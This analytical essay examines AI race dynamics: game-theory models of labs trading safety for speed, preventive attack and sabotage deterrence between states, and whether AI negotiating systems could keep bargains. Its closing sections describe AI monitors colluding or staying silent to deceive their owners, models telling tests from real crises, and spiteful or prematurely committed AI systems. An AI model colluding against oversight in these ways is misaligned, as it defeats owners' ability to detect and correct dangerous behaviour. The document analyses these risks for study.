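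Restraint by one lab reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as binding all three. If one lab slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. UChicago Harris's account of the Bueno de Mesquita model is more optimistic, because a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too.

In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the number of labs. Rivals slow down if

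$$\frac{P}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two labs the right side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times the ordinary business, and with four more than eight times. A cautious lab might therefore set an example in an industry of two and create an opportunity for others in an industry of four.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also reduces risk less than it first seems. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the labs would raise their research share to 75 percent, the most the requirement allows, because safer technology makes racing less dangerous. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed.

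Open publication could have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, they would all advance together, so moving faster would no longer help any of them win the prize. Because its research would also advance every other lab, each lab would have to consider the danger from all of them. The hurdle would again fall to $r$. In practice, labs would be tempted to delay publication or keep their best work secret, and either would bring back the race. Foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out, could also read the findings.

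### Does secrecy help?

In Armstrong's model ignorance is safest, but each team chooses its level of safety only once. Developers who can watch one another may be able to agree to slow down and respond if one cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, and a firm's top speed is 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by staying level with safety research.

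A firm's profits grow at a rate $a$ as it advances and shrink at a rate $b$ as its rival advances. Pacing means advancing at a fraction $g$ of racing speed, so if both firms race instead, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(a-b)$. If the danger is below $(1-g)(a-b)$, racing is worth more to both firms and pacing cannot last. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up growth of $(1-g)a$. If the danger is above $(1-g)a$, slowing down is better even against a rival that never will, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

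When the danger is between the two thresholds, both outcomes are possible. With $a$ at 2, $b$ at 1 and $g$ at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the danger is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead. If it expects its rival to race forever, it earns 1.5 percent less by slowing down until the rival catches up than by racing. If it expects the rival to pace too once they are level, slowing down is the better choice. The two states racing for military AI faced the same problem once the reward for racing alone had fallen.

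Unreleased models make that restraint harder to sustain, as well as making it harder to count the leaders. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only on release, six months after they are built. If firms that develop safely advance at half speed, a firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival could respond. When the danger is between the two thresholds, pacing can break down once the delay exceeds some limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator see their internal models.

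*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, even when states cannot retaliate. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, while states that learn they are close may cut safety to get ahead. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, so discovering a close rival is as harmful as it can be. If luck matters more, states gain less from taking a last-minute risk, and openness may do more good than harm.

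However, inspections might help more at some stages of the race than at others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

### How people behave when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each round, participants chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Choosing Unsafe more often raised participants' risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the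 group.

Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. They had also predicted that people who disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often, but the data did not support this either.

In further exploratory analyses, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen it. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a participant was ahead. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.11$). By the same estimates, participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.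 The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is therefore weaker than the evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices, and another experiment should test both.

All the races had two players, so the experiment cannot show whether more competitors take more risks. In a race with five players, four would be behind, which might lead them to take more risks. But each player would also see four rivals' choices, some of them perhaps careful, and might stop trying because its chance of winning is so small. Participants who chose Unsafe in the experiment endangered only their own payoffs, whereas the developers in the mathematical models endanger everyone's.

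### What makes the number matter

The models can be compared by what happens to a developer's incentives when competitors are added:

| Model | Gain from taking more risk | Added danger that the developer counts | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no team knows any capability | Unchanged | Falls | Rises, unless all teams remain fully safe |
| Polborn | Falls | Almost unchanged | Falls from two players on |
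| Gan, hazard divided among labs | Highest with three labs | Falls | Rises |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | Highest with three labs | Unchanged | Rises in the calculated cases |

Developers have a reason to race because most of the prize goes to the winner. Making the prize depend less on speed can lower the risk as much as removing a competitor. In Gan's calculations, halving the advantage of arriving early lowers the risk for three labs to 49 percent, slightly below the 53 percent for two labs with the full advantage. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend Armstrong's model to include a promise to donate part of the prize. Suppose that five teams know one another's capabilities, and that each would dislike a rival's victory as much as a disaster but find a donation to good causes only 40 percent as bad. If the winner must give away half the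 prize, the risk in the example with $\mu$ at 2 drops from 67 to 52 percent.

The closeness of the race may matter more than the number of developers in it. When the teams in Armstrong's model know one another's capabilities, the leader responds only to the team in second place. Adding a team further behind changes nothing, but adding one just behind the leader can remove nearly all of the leader's safety margin. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index. By this reasoning, most of the pressure on each company came from the other, and a dozen weaker companies would have added little. The weaker companies could still have accidents if their models were capable enough. Armstrong's model leaves out this danger because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

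The effect of a new developer also depends on where its computing power comes from. Gan assumes that a fourth lab has as much computing power as each of the other three and takes none from them. If four labs split the computing power of three equally, his formula for research progress implies that each would advance at about 87 percent of its former speed, provided it devoted the same share of its computing power to research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the total fixed and find that risk still rises, because the firms use less of it for safety. Chips are now so unequally distributed that many newcomers would fit neither case. Under Gan's formula, a lab with one thirty-sixth of the leader's computing power would advance at a sixth of the leader's speed, too slowly to stay close for long unless it could copy the leader's work.

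## Would a state attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive AI lead?

A company that falls too far behind to catch up loses its market, but a state in that position may fear for its independence and has armed forces it could use. Some writers on AI therefore expect the race to lead to sabotage or war before anyone gains a decisive lead. Others think nuclear weapons remove most of the reason to attack.

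### Why a promise might not be enough

States may fear that advanced AI would give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rival could dominate all others whatever they did. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance of this above 50 percent if one country alone develops superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A treaty signed beforehand would offer little protection. States usually keep treaties because they would lose trade or allies by breaking them, and a country with a decisive advantage could ignore those losses. Delaney adds that rivals would welcome another country's superintelligence if they could be sure it would share the benefits, but they can't be sure, so they might attack.

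*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why a state leading in AI would find it harder to reassure its rivals than states do in ordinary diplomacy. First, a penalty for breaking a promise that seems large today may seem trivial to a government whose economy AI has multiplied. Second, even if rivals knew the government's current intentions perfectly, those intentions could change, because new leaders may take office or the current ones may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

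Rivals may also fear a project whether or not it goes as planned. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a developer that keeps control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, while one that loses control endangers everyone. They expect states to disable threatening projects rather than wait to see whether the developer keeps control.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worries that governments may have little time to adapt. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and to set up hotlines and regular talks, but AI could transform the balance of power within weeks or months. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might strike on incomplete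 information.

If this argument is right, it also undermines the case for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that people who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put their survival first. On those assumptions, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded.

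### What an attacker would have to weigh

The most direct assessment of the risk comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

1. The expected shift in power. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.
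2. How well each method of prevention would work.
3. How much each method would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows the technology works and can use it to make an attack more effective. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches both conclusions again. But they are judgements based on scenarios, and no data exist to test them.

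A rough inequality shows how the four variables combine. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if nobody stops it, $h$ the chance that it would then crush the attacker, and $e$ the share of this danger that an attack would remove. Let $x$ be the chance that the attack leads to a nuclear war, and suppose that such a war would be $k$ times as bad as being crushed. Leaving aside the attack's other costs, it pays only if

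$$q \times h \times e > k \times x$$

Suppose the rival is certain to develop superintelligence alone, and take Delaney's lower figure of 0.5 for $q$. If $h$ is 0.5, $e$ is 0.4 and $k$ is 1, attacking is the better choice as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 10 percent. A commenter on Delaney's essay who had also studied the question put $q$ below 0.1, which lowers the limit to less than 2 percent. If nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination, both limits fall by half.

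Much of the disagreement about preventive war is therefore about $q$. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion about the risk and Burdette at the low end. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will achieve one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary thinks each of these is 50 percent likely given the ones before it, it should put the chance of all three at 12.5 percent.

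*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives arguments for and against expecting a state to attack a rival over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one going to war with a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take that risk again to deny a rival a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. According to the paper, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

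### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon's theory of commitment problems is the basis of Delaney's argument, but Fearon does not think AI is likely to justify a preventive war. In a 2025 chapter, he stresses that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made one country vastly richer than its rivals, that country could not safely conquer a rival with nuclear weapons.

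To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that left the enemy unable to retaliate or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear launchers and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The probability of destroying all of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one.

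That calculation's assumption of independence is weak because disabling the communications between leaders and their forces could affect many launchers at once. Two guests in a podcast interview with Rodriguez considered a cyberattack the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, though they thought it would still be extremely hard to be nearly certain of success. Fearon replies that states can isolate these networks from outside ones. He adds that a network failure would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

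A perfect defence faces similar problems. The defender must stop nearly every incoming weapon, while the attacker can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably or deliver weapons in other ways. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first is unlikely to bring a sudden military advantage large enough to justify panic or a preventive attack.

Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more effective until the other side adapts, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. AI might also help a country seize territory that its rival considers less than vital. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Lawfare also raises the concern that states will adopt high-risk strategies if they think AI is eroding their ability to threaten a nuclear strike.

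Fearon is also sceptical of arguments that assume superintelligence could do anything physics permits. If it could, the rational response would be to destroy AI projects everywhere, including one's own, because no government could be trusted with such power. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They are right, but their point supports a general fear of superintelligence more than a specific plan to attack, since an attacker needs some idea of what it is preventing and when that would happen.

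The more serious objection is that leaders act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist with another chapter in the same volume, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Nuclear weapons normally give a state two reasons not to attack a nuclear rival. Its own weapons protect it from the rival's future strength, and the rival could retaliate now. A leader who thinks AI will soon make the country's own weapons useless loses the first reason and may conclude that the country must attack while those weapons still work. Fearon's argument therefore does much more to make governments safer if it convinces them than if it convinces only scholars.

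### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter one another with the threat of attack, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to disable any rival project that made a bid for dominance, by methods ranging from covert interference to physical attack. States that expected this would not make such a bid.

MAIM's name resembles mutual assured destruction, but it relies on the threat of ruining a project before it succeeds, whereas a secure second strike deters an attack through the threat of retaliation afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the people running a project may fear sabotage even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

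RAND's main criticisms appear in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The most basic is that states have no obvious threshold for acting. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise says that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and finds that MAIM does not meet the usual conditions for it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts this unclear threshold with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

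Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM has a red line, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious, while a foreign intelligence service might struggle to tell whether AI systems do a quarter of a company's research or nearly all of it.

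RAND's second criticism is that intelligence about a rival's AI will be too unreliable to justify starting a war. The critics fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan includes inspections and regular talks to improve that intelligence. They are right that states may attack without announcing any doctrine. But a public threat could make restraint harder, because a government that ignored an apparent violation would damage its credibility.

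Estimates of how long a state would have to respond also differ. Abecassis suggests that self-improving AI could become superintelligent in days or weeks. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections range from months to years, which would leave time for sabotage.

Even a credible threat may not deter. Rehman and colleagues note that stopping a project voluntarily costs about as much as having a rival destroy it, so a state may as well try. Suppose success would be worth $V$, sabotage would work with probability $s$, and a failed attempt would cost the state $K$ more than never having tried. Trying is worth $(1-s)V - sK$, so the threat deters only if

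$$K > \frac{1-s}{s}\,V$$

If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, the extra loss must exceed a quarter of the value of success, and if it works half the time, the full value. Wasted investment counts towards $K$, but it may not be enough when the prize is as large as world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja propose raising $K$ through escalating responses. They also argue that MAIM is still useful if it only slows a determined rival or makes it choose safer methods, which is a more modest claim than deterrence and easier to defend.

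Finally, a state may lack adequate means of sabotage. RAND's critics doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, argue that the leading projects depend on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), see mutual deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, because it would slow both sides. But they expect sabotage to become harder over time, because more efficient methods may eventually make very large data centres unnecessary and AI may help defenders detect intruders.

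### Making an attack pointless

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes protecting AI projects instead of threatening them. It takes the Cold War as its model and calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AGI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

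Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, makes a similar proposal, with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this logic. Dispersed and well-protected data centres would restore it by lowering $e$ in the inequality above.

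Seven months before the Rideout strategy came out, Hendrycks and Khoja had already rejected one of its main elements in their reply. They advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and they expect a hidden, heavily protected race to cause panic. Their objection is strongest while the protected sites are being built, because a government that sees its rival moving AI work there may decide to attack before they are finished, for the same reason that declining states attack rising ones.

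Both positions depend on what superintelligence can do. Protecting every project means accepting that one of them may win, which is reasonable if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving anyone absolute dominance. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the first superintelligence could overwhelm everyone else, protecting every project would prevent anyone from stopping it. The Rideout strategy's second element, countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, is meant to reduce the danger if a rival pulls ahead.

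A third approach is to lower $h$, the chance that the winner would crush the others. Patell and Guest consider public commitments, laws and internal controls on how the American government could use powerful AI. They think it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance this way, but that such measures could help if the rival was unsure. In the first numerical example, lowering $h$ from 50 to 20 percent would reduce the highest risk of nuclear war that an attacker would accept from 10 to 4 percent.

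Kreps disagrees with Brundage about speed. She argues in her chapter that the danger comes mainly from a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quicker transition could be safer if governments could follow it. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress. If companies keep their best models secret, a faster race would leave rivals with less time to correct their mistakes.

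### What the number of contenders changes

When several developers have similar capabilities, any one of them should be less likely to gain a lasting lead. In Armstrong's model of an AI race, the average lead shrinks as more teams join. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the gap between two countries matters more than whether one has crossed a threshold, and that a country close behind the leader is unlikely to lose its power to it.

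The faster AI progresses, the closer a follower must be to keep the leader from gaining a decisive lead. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level, and a rival reaches that level three months after the leader. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. Developers that seem close today could therefore end up far apart just when the leaders become dangerous.

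A close pack also makes an attack on one rival less useful, as Copeland argued about great powers in general. Suppose that one of $n$ contending states is certain to gain a decisive advantage, that each is equally likely to do so, and that destroying one programme divides its chance equally among the rest. A state's danger from its rivals is $(n-1)/n$ before the attack and $(n-2)/(n-1)$ after it. The attack therefore reduces the danger by

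$$\frac{n-1}{n} - \frac{n-2}{n-1} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}$$

| Contending states | Reduction in danger from destroying one rival's programme | Highest risk of nuclear war at which attacking pays | Possible pairs of attacker and target | Yearly chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 10% | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 17 points | 3.3% | 6 | 6% |
| 5 | 5 points | 1% | 20 | 18% |

The third column assumes that an attack succeeds 40 percent of the time, that the winner would crush the others half the time, and that nuclear war is as bad as being crushed. The last column assumes that each state has a 1 percent chance a year of wrongly concluding that a given rival is about to gain a decisive lead, independently of the others.

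With $n$ contenders there are $n(n-1)$ possible attacks, and as that number rises, the gain from each attack falls by the same factor. If the chance of each attack were proportional to its gain, the total risk would be the same for any number of contenders. But governments probably need a substantial gain before they risk nuclear war, and in that case having more contenders lowers the total risk.

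False alarms weaken this protection. If a government wrongly believes that one rival has pulled well ahead of the others, destroying that rival's programme will seem far more valuable than the table suggests. At least one government is also more likely to make this mistake when more of them are watching one another. The figures overstate this effect if several governments rely on the same intelligence, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

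When more states could attack, each may also leave the attack to another, as in the volunteer's dilemma. This makes war less likely but also weakens MAIM, which depends on projects expecting a response. States are less likely to leave sabotage to others when they would lose little by carrying it out. If stopping the project is worth ten times what a state would lose by acting, rather than twice as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of five states acts rises to 94 percent. More potential attackers might therefore make open war less likely without reducing sabotage much.

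Only the United States and China are close to the AI frontier, but seven other states have nuclear weapons. A state outside the race that fears domination could remove the entire danger by stopping a lone contender, but if there are two, stopping one may let the other win. A lone leader would therefore be the most tempting target for outsiders. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. Helping such a country become a contender might make it less desperate, but would also give other states one more rival to fear.

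An outsider could avoid helping the other contender by disrupting something that both depend on. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Adding developers would do little to protect any of them from such a disruption if they all bought their chips from the same place.

Having several developers in one country does not necessarily reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. China may likewise see three leading American companies as a single rival with more data centres to destroy. That would make an attack harder, but it would not make the United States seem less threatening.

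The evidence for these effects varies:

| Effect of adding contending states | Effect on the risk of attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The average lead shrinks | Lower | Modelled by Armstrong and colleagues; whether a small lead stays small is inference |
| Destroying one programme achieves less | Lower | Inference, with arithmetic based on equal chances |
| More governments can raise false alarms | Higher | Inference, with assumed error rates |
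| Each state waits for another to attack | Lower | Modelled in the volunteer's dilemma, but not for attacks on AI |
| Outsiders gain less from stopping one project | Lower | Inference |

Game theorists have begun to model the AI race. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* studies rivals' decisions about whether to accelerate development. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, that could give rivals a reason to cooperate. A useful next step would be a model in which three or more states choose between racing, waiting and attacking, with imperfect information about one another's progress.

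The closest historical precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, but most of the targets had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from striking China's programme partly because each feared how the other would react. But China was then far weaker than either of them, whereas today's leading AI states can destroy each other's cities.

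## Would AI systems keep bargains better than states, and does their number matter?

A government can't easily prove that it has no secret weapons programme, and it can't bind its successors to a promise. Fearon blamed most wars between rational states on secrets and unreliable promises. An AI system that negotiates for a company or a state might avoid both problems, because a rival could in principle read its code and its owner could fix its behaviour in advance. Two such systems might therefore settle a dispute that their owners could not.

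### Programs that read each other

In the earlier game about a race for military AI, both states raced and received a payoff of 2 each, although they would have received 3 each if both had held back. A promise by one side alone does not solve games of this type, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes, but conditional promises can. The idea of conditional promises goes back at least to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining, according to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021).

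The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea an exact form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing what to do. Suppose both submit a program that holds back if the rival's program is identical to it and races otherwise. Both then hold back and get 3. A player that submits anything else causes its rival to race, and gets at most 2. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and cannot punish a cheat later.

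The rule also works for larger groups if each program holds back only when all the programs are identical. In theory, fifty systems could keep this bargain as easily as two, but in practice a single misplaced character in one program would make all fifty race.

A more flexible program holds back if it finds a mathematical proof that its rival will hold back against it, and otherwise races. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two such programs will both find the proof if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs to prove what the other will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this in a form that a computer can check, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium too, so readable programs make restraint possible but do not guarantee it.

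### Showing a secret without losing by it

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended this approach to private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). In these games, one side's program can reveal a secret on condition that the other side's program will use it only in an agreed way.

In the earlier dispute over $100, State A was unsure whether war would cost B $10 or $30. It accepted a 30 percent chance of war and got $65 on average. Suppose A's program instead commits to demand $75 if B proves that war would cost it $30, and $55 if B proves that war would cost it $10. A then gets $69 on average, and B gets $5 more than before in either case. B's program hands over the evidence only after checking that A's program will keep to these demands and will not use the evidence to plan an attack. Japan had no such assurance in 1904, when showing Russia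 its strength would have revealed its plans.

The number of parties affects whether such programs can run at all. One way to learn what a rival's program will do is to simulate it, but the rival may be simulating the first program in turn, and so on for ever. The usual solution is to give each simulation a small chance $\varepsilon$ of stopping and simply cooperating. With $n$ parties, each simulation starts on average

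$$(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)$$

further simulations, one for each of the others unless it stops. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 percent, that is 0.95 with two parties, so the chain eventually ends. With three parties it is 1.9, and the simulations may multiply without end. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a shared source of randomness that tells all the programs to stop at the same point. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes, two parties do not need one. Three or more rivals would need a random source that they all trust.

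The ability to prove one's strength can also leave weak defenders worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak. The system has an incentive to reveal strength, because the attacker then stays away. But an attacker that knows this will take silence as a sign of weakness, so its uncertainty no longer protects a weak defender. Only a binding commitment to stay silent in both cases would restore that protection.

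### Committing too soon

A system that can commit itself to a bargain can also commit itself to a threat. Suppose two systems dispute a resource. If both compromise, each gets 2. If only one holds out, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both hold out, they fight and get nothing. If one system visibly commits to holding out before the other has committed, it gets 3, because its rival prefers 1 to nothing. If both commit to holding out before either sees the other's commitment, they fight.

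Daniel Kokotajlo called this danger a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Each system has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought carefully about its rivals, and even to avoid learning what they have already committed to. Greater intelligence may not help much, because the advantage goes to whoever stops deliberating first. States have a weaker form of this problem because they can seldom bind themselves so firmly. A prime minister who makes a rash threat can usually find a way to back down.

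Commitments can also clash without greed or haste. Suppose one developer has 60 percent of the computing power in a joint project and another has 40 percent. The first builds a system that insists on sharing the profits in proportion to computing power, and the second builds one that insists on equal shares. Together the systems demand 110 percent of the profits, so they can't agree, even though each rule is defensible and neither side is hiding information.

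Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from Fearon's causes of war and examines how AI systems could make credible promises and bargain peacefully. One proposal for limiting the damage from failed threats is to give a system a surrogate goal, something harmless that it values as much as its real interests. Rivals could then threaten the surrogate goal instead, and nobody would lose anything of value if they carried out the threat. This works only if rivals believe that the system really values the surrogate goal.

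In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Sammy Martin and DiGiovanni argued that highly capable systems might still end up in conflicts that leave all of them worse off. A conflict that is terrible for people might also do little harm to the systems themselves. A spiteful system would count its rival's losses as a gain. If each side in Fearon's example cared as much about hurting the other as about its own share, the bargaining range would shrink to a single split of $50 each.

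### Code that a rival cannot check

Program equilibrium requires each player to know which program the other will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the rival but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the case of military AI means that both sides race.

Current AI models are close to that case. A model's file consists of billions of numbers, and an inspector can't tell from reading them how the model will act in a crisis. Tests help only if the model can't distinguish a test from a real crisis. A developer could also show its rival one model and run another in a data centre the rival doesn't know about.

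Partial knowledge may be enough, though. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight simple programs, varying how much a player's information reduced its uncertainty about the rival's program. Programs that needed at least 50 percent confidence before cooperating could sustain full cooperation once information about a rival's behaviour removed 14 percent of the uncertainty. Programs that needed 80 percent confidence required a 48 percent reduction. At that level every simulated population ended up cooperating fully, but at 47 percent every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that needed certainty had to know exactly which program they faced. The study covers only two players at a time, and its programs are far simpler than language models, so the percentages are of little use for predicting real negotiations.

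Even perfectly readable code binds only the system that runs it. If the owner can retrain, replace or switch off that system, its promise lasts only as long as the owner wants to keep it, and states still face their usual commitment problem. An owner could solve this by giving up control of the system, but people who worry about AI accidents want owners to keep that control. States can already bind themselves to some extent through laws and constitutions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that institutions able to change their own structure could make and reveal conditional commitments much as software could. AI systems that their owners can override may therefore be only somewhat better at keeping bargains than the governments that use them.

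### What changes with many systems

More systems mean more commitments that can clash. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of committing to hold out before it sees what the others have done, and any two that do so will fight. The chance of a fight is then 1 percent with two systems, 8 percent with five and 26 percent with ten. If all the systems followed the same bargaining rule, their number would matter much less.

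Using copies of one model would make it easy to get a common rule, but the systems would be less independent. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that received the same traffic warning kept reacting in the same way, which left the group worse off. The paper attributes this to the models' similarity. Ten systems from ten companies could behave like a single system if the companies had all trained on the output of the same stronger model.

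Similarity and transparency could also help AI systems collude against people. Suppose three systems monitor a fourth, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of reporting dangerous behaviour. There is a 94 percent chance that at least one will report it. If the monitors are copies that all miss the same things, the chance is only 60 percent, and if they agree to stay silent, it is zero. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their simulations as a model of such collusion, so for them the greater transparency that produced it was a danger. The ability to read each other's code could help two rivals keep the peace, but it could also help an AI system and its monitor deceive their owner.

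Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name miscoordination, alongside conflict and collusion, as a way groups of AI systems can fail. A group can do harm that no single system intends or causes. Critch and Krueger (2020) argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* that research on making one system serve one person overlooks such dangers. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a mild example, in which agents correctly learned that a service had recovered and started using it again, but did not spread themselves efficiently across the available services. Miscoordination would be far worse among defence systems, which could each raise their alert level because the others had, and come close to war through steps that each looked prudent.

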